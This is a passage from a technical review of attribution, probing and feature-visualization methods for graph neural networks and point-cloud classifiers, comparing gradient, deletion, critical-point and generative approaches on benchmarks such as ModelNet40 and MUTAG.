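*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) looks less favourable to gradients. It applied one gradient-based edge score to eight graph models on eight datasets. The researchers removed the top-scoring 10% of edges around each node, then separately removed all the others, and combined the two effects into one score from 0 to 100. If an explanation is good, removing the top edges should change the prediction a lot, and removing the others should change it very little. The average improvement over randomly chosen edges was 31.3 points for GFT and 24.3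 for GIT, two models pretrained on many graphs, and 27.2 for GraphSAGE, a standard graph network. The other five models averaged 14 points or less, and GraphMAE improved by only 1.2 on one dataset.

This doesn't contradict the other benchmark, for two reasons. The score here is not an edge gradient at all. It adds the sizes of the gradients for the node features at the two ends:

$$S_{(u,v)} = \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}\right\| + \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\right\|.$$

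An edge between two important nodes gets a high score even if nothing useful passes along it. The formula also ignores signs, so the most similar method in the other benchmark is saliency, which was also weak on edges.

The other reason is that the combined score depends on how much a model uses its edges. The score is the harmonic mean of the drop after removing the top edges and the stability after removing the rest. If removing the best choice of edges lowers the model's confidence by only 0.05, and removing the others also lowers it by 0.05, the score is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.095$, or less than 10 points for a perfect ranking. Some of these models seem to rely little on any particular edges. When Guo and colleagues removed a random half of the edges on four datasets, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points for GAT, a graph network with attention, and by 1.4 for UniGraph2.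 Both are among the five models with small improvements.

The results for PGExplainer are harder to reconcile. Luo and colleagues compared explainers on trained graph classifiers using F1 scores (out of 100). PGExplainer did better than saliency on six of eight datasets, scoring 65.0 against 47.3 on molecules containing benzene rings, for example. GNNExplainer did worse than saliency on six and scored below random selection on the benzene task. The final vectors of trained networks are probably zero much less often than those of the hand-built ones, which would remove PGExplainer's main disadvantage. The reference explanations also describe what determines the correct label, but a trained model may have learned to use something else.

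Integrated gradients has the best record across these tests, at least where a blank input makes sense. PGExplainer depends heavily on what the last layer contains, and the evidence for GNNExplainer on edges is poor in almost every comparison.

### What message passing cannot separate

If two nodes have equal vectors and their neighbours' vectors also match, a message-passing layer gives both nodes the same new vector. The two nodes' vectors can stay equal through any number of layers, even when the nodes belong to different structures.

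Decalin and bicyclopentyl are a real example. Each molecule has ten carbons. Decalin consists of two six-membered rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-membered rings joined by a bond. The carbons in both molecules fall into the same three groups:

| Carbons | Number in each molecule | Carbon neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | One junction, two near |
| Near | 4 | One junction, one far |
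| Far | 4 | One near, one far |

The atoms in each group also have the same element and number of hydrogens. A standard message-passing network therefore gives a far carbon in decalin the same vector as a far carbon in bicyclopentyl at every layer, and the readouts for the two molecules match as well. Limitations of this kind led Matuszek and colleagues to leave rings out of their motifs.

A probe for "belongs to a six-membered ring" can't do better than chance on this pair, however flexible it is. This limit is stricter than the one on rotating features, where a probe with squared terms could recover what a linear probe missed. A probe that predicts ring size well across a whole dataset must be using either something that tends to accompany ring size or ring information that the designers included in the input. Pairs like this one are useful controls, because a probe that succeeds on them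 must be using information that message passing alone could not have provided.

Gradients also fail to distinguish nodes that match in this way. The backward pass travels along the same edges as the forward pass, so in a network with a sum readout, these nodes have equal gradients as well as equal vectors. Any equivariant attribution method must give interchangeable atoms equal scores, but here nodes that are not interchangeable also get equal scores.

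Deletion can give different scores to nodes that a graph network treats identically in the intact graph, because removing each node leaves a different graph. Take a graph made of a six-node ring and a separate triangle, with identical features on all nine nodes. Every node has two neighbours that look the same, so the network computes the same vector for all nine. Deleting a ring node leaves a five-node chain and the triangle, while deleting a triangle node leaves the ring and a connected pair. A network can easily distinguish these two graphs, so the deletion scores may differ.

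### Where and how to probe

Even when the network can distinguish two nodes, the information may be in a different layer or node from the one a researcher probes. In the Pattern 4 detector, one first-layer feature marks a nitrogen with at least three carbon neighbours, so a linear probe on that nitrogen's first-layer vector would find the property. The last layer holds only two features, which mark whether an atom has the right larger fragments around it. A probe on the nitrogen's final vector could easily miss the property, even though the network used it three layers earlier.

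PGExplainer's scoring network is much like a probe, since it is a small classifier trained on pairs of node vectors. Its problems with the hand-built networks could affect any probe. It cannot recover distinctions that the last layer has erased, and it can learn a shortcut when two properties nearly always occur together. Matuszek and colleagues suspect that *oversmoothing*, the tendency of node vectors in deep graph networks to become alike, could cause the same trouble in trained models.

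The labels used to train a probe can matter as much as the vectors. Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes DeepWalk and Node2vec, two older methods that learn a vector for each node from random walks through the graph. Neither is a message-passing network, but the evaluation works exactly like linear probing: logistic regression on frozen vectors. On Cora, a network of scientific papers sorted by topic, the researchers progressively removed training labels for the rarer topics:

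| Largest class compared with each rare class | DeepWalk recall, common topics | DeepWalk recall, rare topics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as many labels | 84.0% | 24.4% |
| 10 times | 84.9% | 7.1% |
| 20 times | 85.0% | 1.9% |

The random walks don't use labels, so the vectors contained the same information about the rare topics throughout. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that this information was missing.

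The number of neighbours can similarly distort a probe's results. When Guo and colleagues trained the Node2vec classifier on well-connected nodes in DBLP, another network of scientific publications, its accuracy was 76.2% on similarly connected nodes but 43.9% on the least connected ones. The vectors of poorly connected nodes may contain less information, or they may contain it in a form that this classifier can't use. Training a separate probe on the poorly connected nodes would help distinguish these explanations.

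In a message-passing network that sums its messages, a node with ten neighbours tends to have a longer vector than a node with two. A probe can then score well on any property that correlates with the number of neighbours, such as whether a product is popular or a paper is heavily cited. Comparing the probe with a classifier that receives only the number of neighbours would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from that number alone.

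## Attribution in set models and point clouds

Set models have no edges, so an explanation only has to score the elements. The scores depend heavily on how the model pools those elements. PointNet, a widely used network for 3D scans, pools by taking a maximum, which usually leaves most points with a gradient of exactly zero. Many points in a scan also carry nearly the same information, so deleting any one of them may not change the output. Scoring whole regions avoids much of this problem.

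### How pooling divides the credit

The standard set model, described in *Deep Sets* (2017), is the pooled set function $\phi\big(\sum_i \psi(x_i)\big)$. If $p$ is the pooled sum, the gradient for element $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial p_k}\,\nabla\psi_k(x_i),$$

where $k$ runs over the entries of $p$, called channels. Every element receives gradient from every channel. If the model instead takes the maximum in each channel, element $i$ receives gradient only from the channels where it has the highest value. An element that wins no channel has a gradient of zero.

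Suppose three points have two features each, and the final layer computes $2p_1 + p_2$. The table shows how far the output drops when we delete points:

| Deleted | Features | Sum pooling | Max pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | (4, 1) | 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | (1, 3) | 5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| A and B | | 19 | 8 | 3 |

With max pooling, A has the largest value in the first channel and C has the largest in the second, so B gets no gradient. Deleting A lowers the output by only 2 because B, with a value of 4, becomes the maximum in the first channel. Deleting both lowers the output by 8, far more than the sum of the separate drops. With sum pooling and this linear final layer, the separate drops add up. With mean pooling, deleting C raises the output because A and B each get more weight in the smaller set.

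*On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) describes log-sum-exp, a compromise that behaves like a maximum when the values are far apart and more like a sum when they are close. In the first channel, it would give A 72% of the gradient, B 27% and C 1%.

All these pooling functions ignore the order of the elements, so gradients pass the symmetry test with each of them, as the equivariance tests on a Deep Set confirmed.

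### Critical points

PointNet takes the maximum of each feature channel over all points, and its *critical points* are those that supply the maximum in at least one channel. Deleting all the others leaves the output unchanged. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) proves that with $N$ points and $F$ channels, at least $N - F$ points have a gradient of zero. A standard PointNet has 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, so this lower bound is zero, but one point often supplies the maximum in many channels, which leaves many other points with zero gradient. *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification* (Meyer and Reitmann, 2026) puts a similar max-pooling layer in front of a PointNet to select points. The layer kept 40 to 60 of the 1,024 points, and accuracy was 88.36%, compared with 91.09% for an ordinary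 PointNet.

*InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects that critical points describe only the encoder, the part of the network up to the pooling step, and ignore the classifier after it. If the final layer in the example were $2p_1$, C would still be a critical point but would have no effect on the output. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) accounts for the classifier. For each channel where a point has the largest value, it multiplies the derivative of the class score with respect to that value by the gap between the largest and second-largest values. With the original final layer, this gives $2 \times (5-4) = 2$ for A and $1 \times (3-1) = 2$ for C, which matches the deletion scores.

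Critical points also have weaknesses that don't come from ignoring the classifier. Levi and Gilboa deleted between 10% and 90% of the points in each cloud, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a lower score means a better ranking. On PointNet, random deletion scored 68.65 and critical points scored 64.08. Ranking points by the total size of their features before pooling scored 39.20, although this measure also ignores the classifier.

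Feature size ranks every point, whereas the critical points are an unranked set and the remaining points are left in random order. In the example, A and B both have a feature size of 5. Levi and Gilboa therefore describe the measure as a point's potential to contribute rather than its actual contribution. Feature size also can't show which class a point supports.

Feature size is a less reliable guide to a point's importance in networks that mix information between neighbouring points. Li and colleagues tested a related measure, Critical Points++, on PointNet++, which groups points into neighbourhoods. Deleting the points it ranked as *least* important made accuracy fall rapidly. Large features no longer marked the important points in PointNet++. Only 2% of the feature values they examined in that network were zero, compared with about 62% in PointNet.

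### Deleting points and blacking out pixels

Deleting a point from a point cloud changes the size of the input, whereas blacking out a pixel does not change the size of an image. Xing and Lagniez (2026) point out in *MiSS* that many classifiers expect a fixed number of points, and that replacing deleted points with zeros creates artificial points at the origin.

A common alternative is to move unwanted points to the centre of the object, but the network still receives them as input. Li and colleagues gave PointNet a cloud with all 1,024 points at the origin, and it predicted "guitar" with 99.2% certainty. The same cloud is the all-zeros baseline for integrated gradients, so that baseline isn't neutral, even though it satisfies the symmetry conditions perfectly. If the network recognizes a real guitar with 99.9% certainty, the scores for all its points sum to only 0.007, the difference between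 the two certainties.

Hiding a point's features while keeping its position doesn't remove the point either. *J3PA* (2026) notes that a point's presence at a particular location is itself the information in a point cloud.

A different problem is that redundancy can make a single point score near zero even if the model depends on the region around it. Meyer and Reitmann trained PointNets on randomly thinned clouds and still got 83.01% accuracy with 16 points per object. *How Many Tokens Do 3D Point Cloud Transformer Architectures Really Need?* (2025) suggests that transformers for point clouds also need far fewer tokens than they usually process.

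Deleting many points can also give misleading results. When Meyer and Reitmann trained a PointNet on 1,024 points and tested it on 16, its accuracy was only 18.68%. The other experiment shows that 16 points are enough to identify most objects, so much of the loss in accuracy must come from testing at a different density from the one used in training. Deletion tests on point clouds therefore need the same random comparison as those on graphs.

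Xing and Lagniez replace unwanted regions of a point cloud with patches from real training clouds, so the network still receives a full and fairly plausible object. Their method searches for the smallest set of regions that usually preserves the prediction when patches replace all the others. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of 40 kinds of object, the selected regions preserved PointNet's prediction in 90.18% of trials, compared with 84.76% for the best of four rule-based methods. On PointMLP, a deeper network, the figures were 87.01% and 65.82%. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for the same property that the test measures.

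### Gradients towards the centre

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, approximate deletion by asking how the loss $L$ would change if a point moved slightly towards the centre $c$. With their default settings, the score is

$$s_i = -\,r_i\,(x_i - c)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the point's distance from the centre. Apart from the minus sign and the factor $r_i$, this is input-times-gradient with the centre as the baseline, summed over the three coordinates. To justify the approximation, they deleted 100 points from thousands of clouds and compared the results with moving the same points to the centre. PointNet gave the same answer in more than 95% of the pairs.

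They then deleted 200 of the 1,024 points in each ModelNet40 cloud. When deleting the highest-scoring points, they recalculated the scores after every five deletions. DGCNN, in the last row, is a graph-based network that connects each point to its neighbours.

| Network | Accuracy, random points deleted | Highest-scoring deleted | Lowest-scoring deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
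| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

Deleting critical points from PointNet lowered its accuracy only to 58.1%. The scores, though, are computed from the loss for the correct label, which isn't used to identify critical points. This also makes it less surprising that deleting the lowest-scoring points improved accuracy.

Recalculation matters because of the zero gradients. When a channel's winning point is removed, the runner-up takes its place and receives a gradient for the first time. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn, 2022) calculated the saliency map only once per cloud, and the area under PointNet's accuracy curve was 0.89, almost the same as the 0.90 for plain gradients.

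Li and colleagues found that the map selects similar clusters of points in the corners of objects, whichever network it is applied to. They attribute this to the assumption that the centre is uninformative. The formula also gives more weight to outlying points, because for the same slope towards the centre, a point twice as far out scores four times as high.

### Accumulated heatmaps

To avoid the zero gradients, Tayyub and colleagues average the gradient of each channel in the last feature layer over all the points, multiply every point's feature by this average, add up the channels, and set negative totals to zero. In the three-point example with max pooling, the scores are 10/3, 3 and 5/3, one third of the drops under sum pooling. B now gets almost as much credit as A, so the heatmap, like feature size, measures potential contribution.

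The method then deletes the lowest-scoring points, recalculates the scores, and combines the heatmaps by taking each point's highest weighted score. This helps with redundant parts. For one table, only one leg scored highly at first, but all four did after 75% of the points had been deleted.

The area under the accuracy curve was 0.53 on PointNet, compared with 0.90 for plain gradients. The improvement was smaller on DGCNN (0.82 against 0.93) and very small on PointNet++ (0.68 against 0.70).

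The researchers also placed two objects side by side, made heatmaps for one of them, and asked people which object stood out. People chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 51% for gradients and 44% for saliency maps, which is about what guessing would give.

### LIME and InfoCons

LIME, a general method for explaining single predictions, treats the network as a black box. *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs* (2021) adapts it by grouping points into clusters and running the network on many versions of the cloud with some clusters removed. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the class score from the presence or absence of each cluster, giving more weight to versions with fewer clusters removed. Each cluster's coefficient is its attribution score.

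Grouping points improved LIME's results in Levi and Gilboa's experiments. With 128 clusters, LIME's area on DGCNN was 34.80, compared with 55.60 for random deletion. With 1,024 clusters, one per point, it was 52.97, barely better than random. This is likely partly because of redundancy and partly because the regression has eight times as many coefficients to estimate.

Clusters may not match recognizable parts, so *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation* (Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel, 2025) uses a separate network to divide objects into parts such as wings and engines. It measures the effect of removing a part and, separately, of keeping only that part. The two results can disagree because a chair may still be recognizable without a part that would be enough to identify it on its own.

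InfoCons looks for points that preserve the prediction while passing on as little other information as possible. It trains a small network to produce a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, from the features $z$ at a chosen layer. Random noise $\epsilon$ with typical feature values replaces whatever the mask removes:

$$\hat{z} = m \odot z + (1-m)\odot\epsilon.$$

Training rewards correct predictions from $\hat{z}$ and penalizes the distance of $\hat{z}$ from pure noise, with a weight $\beta$ that sets the balance. The classifier therefore influences the mask during training, which addresses the main objection to critical points. After training, explaining a new cloud takes one forward pass.

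Li and colleagues compared the methods on DGCNN by deleting the 500 highest-ranked points from each of 2,468 ModelNet40 clouds:

| Method | Accuracy after deletion | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, calculated once | 89.87% | 0.05 |
| Saliency map, 20 rounds | 79.86% | 0.85 |
| Critical Points++ | 75.08% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, calculated once | 73.50% | 0.01 |
| LIME, 100 runs | 67.99% | 0.54 |
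| InfoCons, 20 rounds | 63.70% | 0.29 |
| LIME, 1,000 runs | 45.22% | 4.54 |

LIME has an advantage here because it chooses clusters by deleting them, and the test also works by deletion. Li and colleagues warn that a large drop may mean only that the remaining cloud looks unlike any real object. The saliency map did much worse than in Zheng and colleagues' own test, where deleting just 200 points lowered DGCNN's accuracy to 64.2%. Recalculating the map less often, every ten points for 20 rounds, may explain part of the difference.

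InfoCons ran on eight networks, including graph-based and transformer models, but each needed a suitable choice of layer. When the layer was poorly chosen on PCT, a transformer, no adjustment of the other settings produced a coherent part of the object. PGExplainer has a similar weakness on graphs.

### Comparisons across architectures

The broadest recent comparison uses point-cloud videos of people performing actions such as kicking or waving. Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, tested a convolutional network, a transformer and a state-space model on the same 40 clips. The scores are areas under the curve of the predicted class's probability as points disappear, so lower is better:

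| Method | Convolutional | Transformer | State-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.950 | 0.929 | 0.902 |
| Deleting random points (OccAM) | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Attention in the last layer | – | 0.591 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.230 | 0.329 |
| Deleting one region at a time | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.246 |
| Wang's method | 0.217 | 0.219 | 0.269 |

The rankings were similar on all three networks, which suggests that the structure of the data matters more here than the architecture. Attention performed poorly even on the transformer. On a larger set of 287 clips, it scored 0.542, while a map that marked moving points without using the network scored 0.505.

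Wang's method replaces a region with a motionless clump of points and averages the effect over many random combinations of other replacements. The averaging addresses the problem that A and B illustrate in the three-point example. Replacing one region at a time became less accurate when Wang divided the body into 24 regions instead of 12, because several regions then covered each body part. Its score, where lower is better, rose from 0.272 to 0.334, while the averaged version's score stayed about the same, at 0.212.

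Tests that add points are much less informative than tests that delete them. Adding points in random order scored 0.920 (higher is better) and beat most of the attribution methods, because a few scattered points already outline the whole body.

Gradient maps can also depend little on what the model has learned. After Wang randomized all the transformer's weights, the input-times-gradient map still had a correlation of 0.81 with the original, compared with −0.10 for Wang's method.

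A depth sensor never returns exactly the same points twice, so Wang also sampled new points from the same scenes. The correlation between the old and new attribution maps was 0.92 for integrated gradients, 0.71 for deleting regions and 0.62 for Wang's method, which has to redraw its regions each time. Averaging over body parts raised the correlation for Wang's method to 0.82.

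## Feature visualization on point clouds, graphs and text

Attribution and probing start from a real input, but feature visualization has to build one, and gradient ascent alone seldom produces anything recognizable. For images, researchers solved this by adding assumptions about what images look like. Most of these assumptions concern neighbouring pixels, which point clouds, graphs and text don't have. Researchers can use other assumptions for point clouds and graphs, but it is often unclear how much of the result comes from the network rather than from those assumptions.

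### Images and their priors

In a survey of the method, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an image classifier, without any penalty on unnatural images. The classifier labelled the resulting static a bell pepper. The survey covers three main remedies:

- Smoothness: the usual penalty on differences between adjacent pixels is called total variation. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect.
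- Random movement: shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still excite the unit after a small movement.
- Learned priors: a generator network $G$ turns a short code $h$ into a realistic image, and gradient ascent changes the code instead of the pixels, maximizing $a(G(h)) - R(h)$, where the penalty $R$ now applies to the code.

The first two remedies improve only local texture, so the image may contain several scattered pieces of pepper, whereas the generator produces whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues interpret all three as ways of following the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$, where the first term comes from the network and the second from the prior. The resulting image is therefore a compromise between how strongly it excites the unit and how likely it is under the prior.

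These remedies require a grid of pixels but not a convolutional network, so they should also work on vision transformers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one method to three convolutional networks and a transformer, ViT-B/16. The method moves the image randomly and adjusts its frequencies instead of its pixels. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's pictures were more diffuse, with less clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which combines information from the whole image. But the comparison was by eye, and the transformer had more than three times as many parameters as the largest convolutional network, so size may also have contributed.

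### Point clouds: a few points move outward

Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, ran plain gradient ascent on PointNet for 1,000 steps, starting from all zeros, the average of the test objects, or a single real object. The target activation rose, but mainly because a few points moved far outward, and no new shape appeared. The Gini coefficient of the distances, which is 0 when all the distances are equal and near 1 when a few points account for almost all of the total, approached 1 within a few steps. Integrated gradients assigned nearly all the positive attribution to those few points.

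Max pooling is a likely cause. Only the critical points, which supply the maximum in some channel, receive gradient. When a step raises a critical point's value in a channel, that point usually keeps the maximum there, so it receives the next update too. The network also accepts coordinates of any size, whereas pixel values have a fixed range.

The failure led Tan and Kotthaus to test whether moving a single point could change PointNet's prediction, and it could for 98.7% of objects. The figure fell to 44.8% when they replaced max pooling with average pooling, and to 16.7% with sum pooling. The results support the explanation, although the networks without max pooling were less accurate, and changing a prediction is a different task from building an input from scratch.

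The penalties designed for images don't solve the problem. Total variation compares each entry with the next one in the array. In an image, the next entry is a neighbouring pixel, but in a point cloud it may be a point anywhere on the object. A penalty on large coordinates restrains the outliers, but it doesn't specify what shape the remaining points should form.

### Three repairs

*Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs* (Tan, 2022) uses a learned prior instead. An autoencoder compresses a cloud to 128 numbers, and its decoder turns them back into a cloud. Gradient ascent then changes those numbers. A second version adds a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated objects from real ones. A third version also adds noise during training to make the results more varied.

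Two later methods came from the same researcher. Tan (2024), in *Flow AM*, avoids a generator. In PointNet's fully connected layers, real objects of the same class produce similar activations, but the clouds from plain gradient ascent produce quite different ones, even though the final class scores are similar. Flow AM therefore maximizes

$$a_c(X) + (1-\beta)\sum_l \alpha_l \cos\big(\omega_c^l,\, h^l(X)\big) - \beta\,C(X) - B(X),$$

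where $h^l(X)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$ and $\omega_c^l$ is its average over the test objects of class $c$. The term $C$ pulls outlying points back and spreads out those bunched near the centre, while $B$ penalizes coordinates outside the dataset's range. Without $B$, only 5% of the generated clouds stayed within that range, compared with 92.5% with it. Without the layer-matching term, the cloud became a featureless sphere.

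The third repair, from *DAM* (Tan, 2024), uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an object by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, the classifier's gradient also moves the point cloud slightly towards the chosen class. The original classifier was not trained on very noisy clouds, so a copy trained on them guides the early steps, and the original gradually takes over.

The table compares these methods on PointNet and ModelNet40. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each generated point to the nearest point of a real object. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the network's internal activations for generated and real objects. Lower values are better for both. The last column gives the target class's output before conversion to a probability.

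| Method | Chamfer distance | FID | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.324 | 0.176 | 16.6 |
| Penalty on large coordinates | 0.139 | 0.256 | 6.3 |
| Blurring | 0.148 | 0.420 | 6.2 |
| Total variation | 0.376 | 0.092 | 6.0 |
| Flow AM | 0.081 | 0.077 | 16.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.044 | 0.016 | 10.5 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator | 0.086 | 0.018 | 7.0 |
| Autoencoder with discriminator and noise | 0.074 | 0.014 | 8.1 |
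| Diffusion | 0.045 | 0.009 | – |

The diffusion method was also the fastest generative method, taking about 12 seconds per object compared with 48 for the plain autoencoder and 201 to 459 for the other two.

Neither distance reliably measures whether a person could recognize the object. In Tan's 2022 experiments, unrecognizable clouds grown from a random start had the same FID as the autoencoder's, 0.016. Clouds of random noise also scored well once the points were spread out enough. Chamfer distance, as defined here, measures only how near the generated points lie to the real object, so a cloud covering just the seat of a chair could score well. Tan combined both distances with a measure of variety, but the random start still got a better score (3.85) than starting from a real object (3.57), which kept the clearest outlines.

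### Does the picture come from the classifier?

To find out, Tan randomly removed up to half of PointNet's weights and generated the pictures again. With half the weights gone, the classifier could barely classify anything, but the autoencoder still produced a recognizable bed. Across all classes, its Chamfer distance rose only from 0.044 to 0.057, so most of the outline must have come from the decoder. Flow AM's pictures lost their shape when just 10% of the weights were removed, and the distance rose from 0.081 to 0.144.

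Flow AM clearly depends on the classifier, but it also uses outside information, since it starts from the average of the test objects in the chosen class and then matches their average activations. A recognizable table shows that PointNet's middle layers retain information about the outlines of tables, but not that the "table" output requires such an outline. The first row of the table above suggests that it doesn't, because a shapeless cloud with a few distant points activates the output almost as strongly as Flow AM's picture.

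The diffusion method needs a further check because its generator receives the class label and could probably generate an airplane from that alone. Running the method with the classifier's gradient switched off would show how much the classifier adds.

Nguyen and colleagues raised the same concern about images in 2019 and had a better way to test it. They trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped. Their generator had been trained on normal photographs, yet the visualizations had the swapped colours, which must have come from the classifier. An equivalent test for point clouds would train PointNet on stretched chairs and check whether the generated chairs were stretched too.

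### Symmetric starts

Symmetry creates a separate problem, whichever prior is used. Suppose that a unit's activation $a$ doesn't depend on the order of the points, and that two points in the starting cloud $X$ are identical. Let $P$ swap them, so that $PX = X$. Since the gradient of an invariant function is equivariant, one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$P\big(X + \eta\nabla a(X)\big) = PX + \eta\nabla a(PX) = X + \eta\nabla a(X).$$

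Swapping the two points also leaves the new cloud unchanged, so they are still identical. They receive identical updates at every later step and can never separate. Momentum doesn't help, because it accumulates the same past gradients for both points.

For example, $a = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ increases as the two numbers move apart. At $(0, 0)$ the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent stays there. If it starts from $(0.1, 0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the gap grows by 40% at each step and reaches about 2.9 after ten steps.

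The same argument applies to other symmetries. If a unit is invariant to wrap-around shifts, a uniform grey image stays uniform because every pixel receives the same update. If a unit is invariant to rotation, a cloud with all its points at the centre can't move, since no direction stays the same under every rotation. Random starting values or noise during the ascent avoid the problem.

Tan tried starting the PointNet visualization with every point at zero. According to the algebra, all the points should have moved together, but individual points still shot outward. This is probably because the derivation assumes a well-defined gradient, which a maximum doesn't have when several points tie. Software commonly sends the whole gradient to one of the tied points, chosen by something arbitrary such as list order, and this breaks the symmetry. Sum pooling would avoid the ties, so the points should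 stay together.

### One picture from an orbit

If $x^{*}$ maximizes an invariant unit, so does every other member of its orbit, because $a(\rho(g)x^{*}) = a(x^{*})$ for every transformation $g$. A single picture therefore shows one arbitrary member of the orbit. In the example above, starting from $(0, 0.1)$ instead of $(0.1, 0)$ gives the mirror-image solution.

This is harmless when the transformations only reorder points, since all the orderings look the same when plotted. But if a classifier is invariant to rotation, the orientation of a generated chair reveals nothing about the classifier. A generator trained on upright chairs will produce an upright one, and a reader could easily mistake that orientation for something the classifier had learned.

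Averaging a point cloud over all its orderings puts every point at the same central position, so it doesn't produce a more representative picture. This probably also explains why starting from an average object helps less on point clouds than on images. The average of many photographs of peppers is a blurry pepper, but point 7 on one chair doesn't correspond to point 7 on the next. Averaging chairs therefore gives a cluster of points near the centre, as Tan found.

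For graph networks, the equally good answers include graphs outside the orbit. Standard message passing can't distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, so each output responds equally to both molecules. If a visualization method produces one of them, the other is equally valid, even though its rings are a different size.

### Building a graph edge by edge

Gradient ascent can't adjust an ordinary graph because its edges are discrete. Replacing them with continuous edge weights would allow small steps, but a molecule with 0.4 of a bond is hard to interpret, and rules such as the maximum number of bonds per atom have no gradient.

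Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, avoid gradients through the graph by training a second network to build it. At each step, the generator chooses a node already in the graph and connects it either to another existing node or to a new one, such as a carbon atom. The reward for a step is

$$R_t = \Big(p_t - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_1\,\overline{\Big(p_{\text{final}} - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big)} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}.$$

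Here $p_t$ is the classifier's probability for the target class, and $\ell$ is the number of classes, so a probability no better than guessing gives no reward. The middle term is an average over ten trial completions of the graph, and the last term penalizes broken rules. If the total is negative, the algorithm removes the new edge. Reinforcement learning then makes choices that were rewarded more likely.

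On MUTAG, the generated graphs for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and nitro groups, which chemists associate with mutations. The results for chlorine were less convincing. Graphs for "non-mutagenic" often contained it, but the generator could also start from chlorine and build a graph that the classifier classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues note that the graphs may not represent real compounds, because the only chemical rule was the limit on bonds per atom.

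The researchers also tested a classifier that distinguishes graphs with cycles from graphs without them. All the generated "cyclic" graphs had cycles and none of the "acyclic" ones did, so they concluded that the classifier very likely works by detecting cycles, but its architecture suggests otherwise. The classifier's only input was each node's number of neighbours, and it averaged the node vectors after two message-passing layers. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, so rings of all lengths must get the same output as a triangle, which was a 75.4% probability of "cyclic". In a long chain, all the nodes except a few near the ends have the same vectors as nodes in a ring. As the chain gets longer, the ends matter less to the average, so the probability of "cyclic" approaches 75.4% even though a chain has no cycle.

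### Relaxing edges to probabilities

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, make gradient ascent possible by giving each potential edge a probability, $\theta_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\omega_{ij})$. At each step, the method draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for every edge and computes a relaxed edge

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right).$$

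If $\omega_{ij} = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.7$, the edge has a value of 0.70 at temperature $\tau = 1$ but 0.9998 at $\tau = 0.1$. Low temperatures therefore push edge values toward 0 or 1, while the formula still has a gradient with respect to $\omega_{ij}$. The random draws also prevent the graph from getting stuck at a symmetric starting point. After gradient ascent, the method samples ordinary graphs from the learned probabilities.

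The objective adds the class score to a second term, which rewards similarity between the graph's internal vector and the average vector for that class in the training data. Like Flow AM, this uses the network's own features to keep the result realistic. On MUTAG, a "mutagenic" graph generated with the second term contained five nitro groups. Without it, the class score was much higher, but the nitro groups disappeared. The term may steer the search back to graphs like those the network learned from, as Wang and Shen argue, but it also makes the nitro groups weaker evidence about the class score itself.

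The best evidence for the method is a case where it revealed a weakness in a classifier that did not show up in its test accuracy. Wang and Shen trained the classifier to recognize several small coloured patterns, and it reached 99.6% test accuracy. For one pattern, House-X, the generated graph had the wrong shape, yet the classifier gave it a probability of 1. Wang and Shen inferred from this graph that the classifier was using a looser rule, based on how many neighbours of other colours each node had. They then found eight incorrect patterns that satisfied this rule and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The classifier labelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs House-X, depending on the pattern.

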